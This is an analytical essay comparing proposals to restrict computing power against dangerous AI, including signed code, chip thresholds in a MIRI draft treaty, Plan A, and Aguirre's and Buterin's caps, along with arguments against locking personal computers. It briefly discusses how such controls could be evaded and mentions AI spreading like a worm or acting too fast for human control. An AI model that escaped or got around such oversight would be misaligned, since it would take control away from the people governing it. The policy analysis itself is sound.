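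It is also uncertain whether anyone can write a suitable rule. Russell told the same subcommittee that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the AI systems that threaten human survival. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that simpler rules would still be valuable, such as a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would not define what AI may do, but it would be an excellent defence against an AI that spreads like a worm.

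### A hobbyist's neural network

Suppose a hobbyist writes a program to train a small neural network to recognise birds from their songs. The network has a million weights, and she trains it on 100,000 short recordings, going through the set ten times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight each time the network processes a recording, so the job needs about 6 × 10^12 FLOP. A gaming card could do this in seconds. Training GPT-4 took about three trillion times as much computation.

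If a programmer's computer runs only signed code, it will refuse to run a program she has written until an authority signs it. Suppose signing is free but takes a day. She might change the program fifty times in an evening while looking for mistakes, and each change produces a new hash that needs a new signature. Her evening's work would then take fifty days. The authority could avoid this delay by giving her a certificate to sign her own programs, as Apple does for people who test apps on their own phones. The signature would then show who wrote the program, which might deter criminals, but nobody would have checked that the program was safe.

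Instead of signing a researcher's program, the authority could sign a general-purpose tool, such as the software that runs programs written in Python, the language most AI researchers use. The researcher's program would then count as data and need no signature. Phones already allow something similar when a signed web browser runs unsigned programs from websites. But the tool would also run anyone else's Python program, including a dangerous one. To prevent this, the authority would have to sign only a restricted version of the tool, perhaps one that stopped AI training after a certain number of operations.

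**Under attestation**, she could start immediately if her computer only had to report the amount of computation. It would report a job of 6 × 10^12 FLOP on a single GPU, far below any threshold a regulator is likely to set, and nobody would see her program or recordings. If the regulator accepted only hashes it recognised, she would face the same delays as with signatures. If her computer did not need a licence and she kept it offline, nothing would stop her from running any program.

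With proof-carrying code, how easily she could comply would depend on the rule. She could easily prove that her program stays within a limit of 10^15 FLOP, because it performs a fixed number of steps and the proof only has to multiply them out. She could also prove that it reads only its own folder and never uses the internet. Good programming tools could write both proofs for her, and she could make all fifty changes in an evening without asking anyone's permission.

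But these rules would do little to prevent misuse. Someone could prove the same facts about a program that runs a downloaded language model and then ask the model how to make a pathogen. The answer would appear on the screen without the program opening any forbidden file or connecting to the internet. To block this, a rule would have to cover the model's output, which would require proving something about its weights.

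Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are generally too messy for such proofs, and they expect most powerful programs with proofs to be ordinary code. A hobbyist might therefore train a network to recognise birds, have another AI work out how it does so, and run a conventional program that does the same thing. Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason why the new program should be slower. But her computer would first have to let her train the network, so even this scheme needs a rule about which training is acceptable.

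### Signed code for chips over $1,000

In the 2026 exchange about halting chip progress, which took place on his LessWrong page, Adam Scholl said he thought it was probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He concluded that only controls far more invasive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, could prevent superintelligence indefinitely. The participant who wanted to halt chip progress disagreed and suggested that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only signed code. That participant was almost certainly Habryka, since Tarleton attributes the proposer's assumptions to him by name.

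Habryka did not think such a rule would meaningfully affect anyone's life. He pointed out that iPhones and Android phones run only signed code, and that most gaming is on consoles that do the same. Tarleton replied that no law requires these restrictions and, more importantly, that people can easily buy unrestricted machines.

Tarleton's reply is persuasive. Someone who finds an iPhone too restrictive can write programs on a laptop, so the popularity of iPhones is weak evidence of how people would react if every fast computer had the same restriction. The Android comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because Android has long accepted apps that developers sign themselves, without anyone else's approval.

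But Tarleton was mainly concerned about a rule that covered all widely used hardware. He accepted that little would change in practice if ordinary processors remained unrestricted. If, in addition, only a few chip makers had to comply, he could see why someone would call the rule no more invasive than nuclear controls.

A $1,000 threshold would cover some gaming hardware as well as data centres. The gaming card that Epoch AI tested in 2025 cost up to $2,500, so its owner would need signed code for games and for any AI model. The threshold would also become less strict over time. If chip performance at a given price doubles every two years, a card as fast as that one will cost less than $1,000 in under three years. Halting progress in chips, which Habryka is willing to do, would solve this problem, but a government that adopted only the signing rule would have to keep lowering the price limit.

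Another participant objected that fast matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in modern AI, has many other uses, so it would be hard to keep people from getting powerful clusters, such as those used to render films. Habryka answered that these clusters could run signed code too, which would be annoying but would make little economic difference outside AI. That seems right for a film studio, which uses the same few programs every day, but less convincing for scientists and engineers who constantly write new code, because they would have the hobbyist's problem at work.

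The rule would not apply to most laptops, which can already run small language models. If it became clear that individuals would be able to cause enormous harm with their own computers in a few decades, Habryka would use that time to develop hardware that blocks dangerous code while preserving the owner's privacy. He did not describe how it would work, though one possibility is a chip that reports only the amount of computation. Scholl thought people might conceivably learn to screen what every laptop does without violating rights more than the IAEA does, but it was not obvious to him that this was possible or that anyone would work out how in time.

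## The case for controlling AI chips and leaving ordinary computers alone

A rule on AI chips could start far above Habryka's $1,000. Companies train leading models on thousands of specialised chips, and hardly any household owns even one. A government could therefore set a limit that stops this training while affecting almost nobody at home. This position has the most detailed plans, including the full text of a draft treaty.

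A high limit is also easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are. To find smaller ones, governments could go through sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips, all without inspecting anyone's home computer.

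The approach works only if governments act before somebody trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that if running a model could by itself cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. Inference needs much less hardware than training, so those measures might well extend to home computers.

### Eight H100s or sixteen

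Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They acknowledge in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that something would be lost, and they don't argue that nine chips, which would cost at least $270,000, are dangerous. They favour a low limit because they think a few people make less progress on interesting projects if it is too low, whereas everyone dies if it is too high. They conclude that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

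The same argument would support a limit of one chip, or Cogliati's 64 KiB, since those are safer still. Someone who favors a limit of eight chips must also believe that a stricter limit would burden people much more or reduce the danger very little further. The greater burden is plausible, because a limit that reached gaming PCs would affect millions of people instead of a few.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their November 2025 draft agreement would require anyone with a group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a monitored facility. A group exceeds this limit if it has more computing speed than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes).

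The draft also limits training runs, whatever hardware they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, using only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the training limits. They assume that someone trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's speed, and achieves half of the rated speed. A person with 16 unmonitored H100s could then secretly pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 would take 40 years at that rate.

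The training ban is strict by the standards of AI companies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the open-weight ones because they think stopping them would be infeasible. Home users would therefore lose nothing when the agreement took effect, but they would wait a long time for better models.

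The draft still allows private ownership of AI chips. Companies could keep their large data centres where they are, under inspection. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a shared facility within 120 days and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to compensate the owners.

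People could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at home, provided they did not link them into a larger cluster, move them around to avoid monitoring or use them for banned training. To prevent anyone from assembling an illegal cluster from these loose chips, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but the draft does not require a register of every chip. The authors expect few loose chips to remain once governments have found the clusters, though they say the limit might have to be lowered to eight.

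### Where home computers meet the limit

Scher and colleagues say that nobody would exceed their limit by owning a few old gaming consoles. They do not check the most powerful home computers against the limit, but anyone can do so using the manufacturers' specifications.

The draft compares chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so 16 of them score 253,184. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, does 419 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and scores 6,704. Dividing one by the other gives 38 cards. The same method gives these results for two desktop computers whose processors share one large pool of memory:

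| Machine | Memory | Number equal to 16 H100s by memory | Number equal to 16 H100s by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 40 | 38 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark (small desktop for AI work) | 128 GB | 10 | about 130 |
| Apple Mac Studio (2025, largest memory option) | 512 GB | 2.5 | over 500 |

Apple does not publish a comparable speed for the Mac Studio, so its last figure rests on outside estimates.

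The limit is high enough that hardly anyone would reach it by accident with gaming cards. Buying 38 of them at the launch price of $1,999 each would cost about $76,000, and they would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as seven electric kettles boiling at once.

Three of the Mac Studios, however, have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, which is over the memory limit, and they cost about as much as a single H100. Someone might well link three together to run a very large open-weight model at home. Their combined speed would be less than a tenth of one H100's, so they would be almost useless for training a large model. But if their shared memory counts as AI memory, the owner would have to move them into a monitored facility.

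The draft's definition of a cluster also causes problems because it includes chips that are simply in the same place. A gaming café with 41 top gaming PCs would have a covered cluster even if nobody there had ever trained an AI. Read literally, the definition could cover an office with 81 laptops that have 16 gigabytes of shared memory each. That can't be the intent, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex. Ignoring any chip with less than a tenth of an H100's speed would exempt the laptops and the Mac Studios, but the café would still need its own exemption.

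The annex could also make it harder for gamers to buy new graphics cards. Under the draft, inspectors would track all newly made AI chips until their owners install them in declared clusters. The draft lists GPUs as AI chips, and the term can also cover hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it. If gaming cards fall under the definition, it is hard to see how shops could keep selling new ones for home use, though people could keep the cards they already had.

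Someone who worked on an earlier draft treaty responded online to a reader's objection. The reader had complained that the text compared H100s with ordinary consumer processors, when the rule would affect consumer GPUs first, and doubted that H100s were thousands of times better than those GPUs. The drafter agreed that an H100 was not a thousand times better than a top consumer GPU, and probably not even ten times better, but guessed that it was between 3 and 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks. The drafter expected the treaty to control desktop GPUs sold for AI work as AI chips, but would leave the exact definition to a technical body.

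The drafter defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how burdensome the treaty would be. They thought banning the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. So people who say they would leave personal computers alone do not always mean to exempt gaming PCs.

### Plan A and the growth of consumer hardware

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also puts AI chips under inspection and leaves ordinary computers alone, but it says what would change this. Under the plan, the United States and China would each want to be sure that the other was not secretly training a dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, partly by using the manufacturers' customer records. Plan A calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5% and used them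 for a secret project would need more than ten years to reach the point where its AI could rapidly improve itself.

Home computers would undermine the agreement if a government could secretly use enough of them to replace the AI chips it had given up. Pooling home machines is difficult and inefficient, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks the Chinese government might barely be able to take over that many, but not secretly.

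Consumer devices might become so plentiful that someone could collect the same amount of computing power without attracting attention. Plan A therefore proposes considering limits if production is on track to double. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

One remedy would be cap-and-trade, which some governments use to limit pollution. A government would decide how much computing power manufacturers may sell to consumers each year and issue permits for that amount, which manufacturers could buy and sell. Consumers would not need a licence, but they would pay higher prices. If a permit for one H100-equivalent cost $500, a gaming card with two-fifths of an H100's speed would cost $200 more, and a laptop with a fortieth would cost $12.50 more.

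The other remedy would be to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Governments could combine the two by requiring permits only for chips that can train AI and allowing unlimited sales of the rest. This would give manufacturers a good reason to switch to the redesigned chips. Alexander expects that they would do so before the limit took effect, in which case there would be no tax.

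He presents this as a mild outcome, and for most people it would be. But a chip that blocks AI training still restricts its owner. The hobbyist with her birdsong recordings could no longer train her network on a new computer. Plan A exempts personal computers only while there are too few of them to matter.

After 2030, the two governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models. Nobody would search personal computers for old ones, but the best model a person could download would gradually fall behind. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that by then training will be too expensive for companies to give the models away.

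To make up for it, Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build something similar. This is in tension with the rest of the plan, since published research would help people learn to train a powerful AI with less hardware. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, but Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research itself.

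Alexander compares the cost of regulating AI chips under Plan A to the cost of American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply still costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent and move the industry from around the 50th percentile of regulation to around the 95th. A chip expert he consulted thought it might start at only the 20th. These are rough guesses, but even a much larger price increase would hardly affect someone buying a laptop.

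### A speed limit for very large AI systems

Berglas wanted to limit the speed of every computer. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would limit the speed of AI systems, and sets the limit so high that no home computer comes near it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He proposes two caps, both of which governments could adjust:

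- No more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any AI model's output, including the computation used to train the model.
- No AI system may run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

The first cap is a thousand times higher than the training ban in the MIRI draft, and no company had reached it when Aguirre wrote. He wants to prevent superintelligence but allow models that can compete with human experts, and he would manage their risks through licensing and strict legal liability. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming any more capable.

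Aguirre's way of counting computation could put a model over his cap even if it is small enough to fit on a laptop. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and his rules count the computation that went into the larger model towards the smaller one's total. But the rules apply where companies train and host models, so they would mainly stop a company from making such a model.

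The second cap is meant to stop an AI from operating too quickly for people to control. It equals the speed of about 100,000 H100s, or ten trillion times the speed of the home computer that Cogliati would allow. If an AI as capable as a person could run on a single H100, the cap would still permit a system of 100,000 such AIs working together, so it would stop only enormous systems.

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Any closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The company that sold the chips would be the governor by default, but several parties could share the role, with permission required from three out of five, for example. The chips would report only how much they were computing.

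The governor could cap how fast a model runs. One way is to give each chip a list of the chips it may connect to, which limits the size of the cluster. The governor could also permit a fixed amount of computation at a time.

By the measure used for the table above, it would take about 2,400 gaming cards to reach Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s. That threshold is about 60 times as high as MIRI's, which puts it further beyond what a household would own. The disadvantage is that someone could own hundreds of H100s without permission, and training on 500 of them for about three weeks could reach the amount of computation that MIRI would ban.

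### A temporary cut in computing power

The limits described so far would always be in force. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, instead proposes a temporary limit for emergencies. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare for superintelligent AI. He says that a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work (quoted in Windows Central).

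He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. According to Bitcoinist, he would turn to the brake only if convinced that something "more muscular" was necessary.

Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer hardware. The AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep working. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while leaving another's running. Any one of the bodies could impose a pause by not signing.

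The brake would stop only hardware with the chip, so it would be weak at first. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and all new hardware has the chip. New hardware would make up 90% of the total after about two years and 99% after about four. To cut computing power by 99% in an emergency, governments would have to adopt the rule several years before they needed it, or add the chip to hardware already in use.

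Once it worked, a 90% cut in AI companies' computing power would be enough to offset progress in algorithms during a two-year pause. At the historical rate, better algorithms would let the remaining tenth of the hardware do nine times as much by the end of the pause, so the companies could still do slightly less than before the cut. Progress in algorithms would probably slow down as well.

Buterin has kept to the distinction between industrial and consumer hardware. In December 2025 he responded to US senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to stop building large AI data centres. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that he preferred preparing the emergency brake to slowing down immediately, and supported treating "super-large clusters" differently from consumer AI hardware. This fits his wider philosophy of speeding up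 technologies that help people defend themselves and keeping power decentralised. A brake on every home computer would centralise power by giving three organisations control over everybody's machines.

### How long the exemption could last

The exemption for ordinary computers depends on their being much less powerful than the hardware needed to train a dangerous AI, and most supporters of chip controls expect that gap to shrink. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, warns that as hardware gets faster, a fixed limit will catch smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps even single GPUs. Plan A argues that an agreement between governments that don't trust each other would become impossible once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. It proposes using the time before then to make AI safe, and aims to finish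 by about 2040.

Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip speed falls 30% a year. If that continues, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The MIRI limit would then apply to equipment that many enthusiasts could afford. Governments could raise the limit, but only if they were confident that 16 H100s were still too few to be dangerous.

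Better algorithms would make it much harder to exempt home computers. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year while hardware also gets cheaper, the cost of the hardware needed to train a given model falls more than fourfold a year. After five years, about $350 worth of equipment could train a model as capable as one that 16 H100s can train in the same time today. Without the limits on research that Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI draft also propose, the exemption might have to end before the computers people already own wear out.

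A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement of Plan A made the same objection, arguing that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power, so small laboratories would be unlikely to find one on their own. If that is right, controlling AI chips also slows the research that would make home computers dangerous. Someone who had worked on the scenario for months preferred a version that tightly restricts the supply of computing power instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms. They thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

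Leaving people's computers alone for longer may mean limiting what researchers can tell each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was open to stopping researchers from sharing certain ideas if there were enough political support, but he worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

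## The case against locking computers that people own

Most supporters of chip controls would exempt personal computers because they see no need to lock them yet. Other people think such a lock would be wrong or harmful even if home computers became dangerous. Some of these critics doubt that AI threatens humanity, but most of the critics' arguments do not depend on that doubt.

### A computer that runs every program but one

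The best-known argument comes from Cory Doctorow (2011), a novelist and digital rights campaigner. His talk *The Coming War on General Computation* is about general-purpose computers, which can run any program. Drawing on the long fight over copyright, he predicted that people with much better reasons than the music industry would soon want computers locked too.

Doctorow thinks a computer is more like a wheel than a car. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. But no legislature would respond to bank robbers escaping on wheels by demanding a wheel that works for everyone else, because nobody knows how to make one. Lawmakers tend to think of a program as a feature, like the phone in the car, so they expect manufacturers to be able to leave it out.

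A manufacturer could not prevent only AI training by removing part of a processor. A processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program if a number is zero. Every program is a sequence of these instructions, so a processor that can run one program can run any other, given enough time and memory. If the manufacturer removed the instruction for multiplication, programs could still multiply by adding repeatedly. AI training would be slower but still possible, and spreadsheets and games would slow down too.

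A manufacturer who wants to block one program has to add another that detects and stops it. If the owner wants to run the forbidden program, the blocking program has to work without the owner's consent and resist removal. Doctorow describes the result as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it", and he applies this description to game consoles and other machines that run only signed code.

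Two examples show how locking computers can go wrong. Sony put hidden software on six million audio CDs to stop people from copying the music. To keep owners from finding the software, it made their computers show false lists of files and running programs. A school district near Philadelphia gave students laptops with hidden software that could operate the camera, and photographed them thousands of times, including when they were asleep or undressed. The school was not trying to block any program, but the case shows how people can use software that the user cannot see or stop.

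Richard Stallman imagined where such locks might lead in his 1997 short story *The Right to Read*. Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that people should be able to study and change the programs they use. In the story, set in 2047, a student is afraid to lend his computer to a classmate because she might read his books, which would be a crime. Another student is in prison for owning a debugger, a tool for examining and altering a program as it runs. People had used debuggers to get around the software that monitored their reading, so a court banned them for everyone except licensed programmers. Free operating systems are also illegal, and nobody can install one without a password that the FBI and Microsoft keep secret.

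In Stallman's story, restrictions on books lead to restrictions on programming tools, because anyone who has the tools can evade the restrictions on books. A lock against dangerous AI would create the same pressure to restrict tools. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for the processor, can produce an AI training program as easily as a game. To enforce the lock, a government would have to restrict compilers or stop computers from running the programs that compilers produce. Part of Stallman's prediction came true quickly, when a 1998 US law made it a crime to distribute programs that break copy protection. But nearly thirty years after he published the story, anyone can still download programming tools such as debuggers for free.

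Doctorow's argument does not apply to the caps that Berglas and Cogliati want. A slow computer with little memory will run any program that fits, and it needs no hidden software to enforce the limit. Software checks do not require spying either, since a proof checker could accept or reject each program without recording what the owner does, and its code could be short and public. It would still block some programs that the owner wants to run, but without hiding anything from them. Doctorow admits that some programs will frighten even him. In a summary of the talk in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, he calls for ways to reduce the harm from general-purpose computers "without recourse to spyware".

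"Secure boot" makes a PC check the signature on its operating system before starting it. Stallman accepts that this can serve the owner if the owner chooses which key the computer trusts. He objects when somebody else chooses, which he calls "restricted boot". His example is PCs designed for Windows 10, which he says carry only Microsoft's key. However, most PCs let their owners turn the check off.

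If owners hold the key, a lock can still keep out an AI that spreads as a worm. It cannot stop owners from training AI at home or misusing it, because they can sign the programs themselves. Someone who agrees with Stallman could therefore support strong locks against intruders while opposing any lock meant to restrict the owner.

### Who would control the controls

David Schneider-Joseph argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that severe controls would probably create more risk than they prevented. People who want to slow AI down often describe a choice between a large risk of extinction and a delay in enjoying AI's benefits, which he says leaves out the danger from the controls themselves. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would have enormous influence and might use it to stay in power permanently, which he considers especially likely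 when many democracies are weakening. He thinks a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction because of the suffering it might cause.

The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. A control is worth having if

d > k × a

A control is worth having if d > ka, where d is how much it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, a is how much it increases the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and k is how bad the dictatorship would be compared with the catastrophe. Suppose a control reduces the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and increases the chance of dictatorship by three. It is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if the dictatorship is one and a half times as bad. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so the condition mainly shows that a supporter of controls has to estimate a as well as d.

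Schneider-Joseph also rejects the comparison with nuclear fuel. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station is not diverting its uranium without asking what people do with the electricity. Chips do thousands of jobs directly, so an inspector has to look at a user's work to find out what the chip is doing.

He had hoped that technology would solve this problem, and he spent many months looking for a mechanism that would block only the excessively risky uses of AI chips and preserve privacy and freedom for nearly all others. He concluded that there probably isn't one, and he knows of no real precedent in the history of computing. His opinion deserves weight because he is an expert on the computations involved in AI and played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. But his failure to find such a mechanism doesn't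 prove that none exists, and his essay does not describe the designs he considered.

One reply is that a chip does not need to identify risky uses if it can limit the amount of computing. Keep the Future Human describes lists of approved connections that would do this, and chips that could shut down outside an approved location. Neither method has to examine the user's program. Limiting computing works if dangerous projects need large clusters and most harmless ones don't.

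That reply is much weaker for a home computer. Asking a downloaded model to help plan an attack takes about as much computing power as asking it for a wedding speech of the same length. To block the first and allow the second, the computer would have to evaluate the content of each request. Schneider-Joseph was writing about AI chips, and he accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are. But his conclusion applies more strongly to locks on personal computers, because counting operations reveals so little about how those computers are used.

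In July 2026 a critic of the AI Futures Project objected that its Plan A, which the project designed partly to prevent a dictatorship, would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do. The plan would promise consumers strict privacy on services using up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on up to 100 million. Up to 100 billion could operate with no such guarantee. At those limits, the strictly private share would be about a millionth of the total. The critic also noted that a government could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. Another participant in the discussion thought this would happen to any such plan, because the people carrying it out would always prefer a version that gave them more power.

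One Plan A author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed much more private computing and dropped the ban on training new open-weight models. The author also asked what the critic would do instead, arguing that without the plan, AI would end up in fewer hands, with less public scrutiny. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project forecasts that under Plan A, by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is less confident and worries that a less idealistic government would ban new open-weight models but not require companies to publish their research.

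The author's reply is a good defence of controls on data centres, because leaving data centres uncontrolled could also concentrate power, but it does not support locking personal computers. A home computer is one of the few places where someone can use AI without a company or government being able to watch, so locking it would remove a protection against the abuse that Schneider-Joseph fears.

### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

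François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued against capping the size of AI models, or the computing power they use, in a 2023 statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He thought such caps were pointless and would not age well, and compared them to size caps on databases. He would consider regulating reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behaviour by the companies that provide it.

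Chollet is right that a model's size does not show what people do with it, just as the size of a database of ten million names does not show whether it is a phone book or a secret police file. But size is more informative about models than about databases, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and supporters of caps fear greater capability.

His argument that limits on training computation will become outdated is stronger. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warned that rules based on training computation could soon be out of date, noting that an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

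Limits on a chip's rated speed have a similar problem. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can do very different amounts of useful work depending on how they are arranged. In an NVIDIA system reported in September 2025, some GPUs do the part of the work that needs the most memory and others do the part that needs the most calculation. The GPUs spend less time waiting, so they accomplish more at the same rated speed. An inspector who multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed would see no change.

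The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, argues that rules on AI would have to become extremely broad to work. If a government restricted models with more than a certain number of weights, a developer could split a model into several smaller ones that exchange messages, or store much of its knowledge as ordinary text. Researchers could also switch to a method the rule does not mention. They have often found several ways to do the same thing. For example, Togelius says that recurrent neural networks can perform about as well as transformers.

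Togelius concludes that an effective rule would have to cover anything an authority currently considered advanced AI, on any device. The authority would need to monitor what people do on their own computers, and its definition of advanced AI would keep changing. He calls this "draconian and an absolute nightmare". He would instead regulate products by their purpose, such as assessing borrowers or diagnosing cancer.

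Togelius's argument is strong against any rule that tries to define forbidden software. It is weaker against limits on hardware, since a model split into ten parts still needs memory and arithmetic for all ten. Berglas also thought that nobody could control AI software, so he wanted to limit computers instead. Togelius sees no credible threat to humanity from AI, so he can reject that solution. Somebody who put the risk at 10% could agree with Togelius about software and still want to limit personal computers. Product rules would not satisfy that person, because someone who trains a dangerous model at home for their own use has no product to regulate.

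Togelius believes that freedom of speech includes a freedom to compute, and some American legislators have tried to protect something similar. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) base this right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), written by supporters of these laws, describes similar bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. New Hampshire's House rejected a separate constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025).

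Critics think right-to-compute laws favour the AI industry. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warns that they will make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as companies are rushing to build data centres.

Montana's law would not rule out every lock. Preventing human extinction is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that it needed to restrict personal computers. That would be difficult as long as controls on AI chips might be enough. The law restrains only Montana's government, so Congress could still impose a national rule.

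### What users would pay

Limits on computers would also cost their owners money, especially if the limits made hardware scarce. The 2026 memory shortage gives some idea of how much. AI orders and long-term contracts now take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, leaving less for phones and PCs. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports December forecasts from the market research firm IDC. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes it gives.

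| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

In two years, the number of phones shipped would fall by a quarter and the average price would rise by half. Part of the price rise comes from cheap phones disappearing, which raises the average even if no phone becomes more expensive. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that phones under $200 would fall from 42% of the market to 19%. In 2027, shipments would fall by 20% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects worldwide shipments to fall by 6% that year, while IDC expects 12.6%. Some manufacturers have also put less memory in their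 phones, so a buyer may pay the same price for a worse device.

Scarce hardware would hurt gaming too. Kundu (2026), in *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*, reported that a memory shortage had raised the prices of graphics cards and disk drives, and that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029.

It is also hard to predict how much scarcity will raise prices. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 had PC prices rising by 6 to 8%, according to Mynavi News' *メモリー高騰でPC市場に下振れリスク、平均価格が最大8％上昇の可能性* (2025). IDC now expects prices in the last quarter of 2026 to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier. A government that planned to make computers only slightly scarcer could similarly underestimate the price increase.

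In the same analysis, IDC expected the shortage of parts to hurt local brands, makers of unbranded PCs and people who build their own computers more than large manufacturers, which have more bargaining power. A lock could widen this gap by adding the cost of certification. If certifying a design cost $1 million, a company that sold five million machines would pay 20 cents per machine, while one that sold 5,000 would pay $200.

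Researchers would lose some of their independence. Those who study how AI models fail may need to change a model's weights and run it again, perhaps thousands of times. They may also need to remove its safety training to find out how easily others could. A computer that blocked criminals from doing this would also block researchers, unless they had a licence or worked for a company with an exemption.

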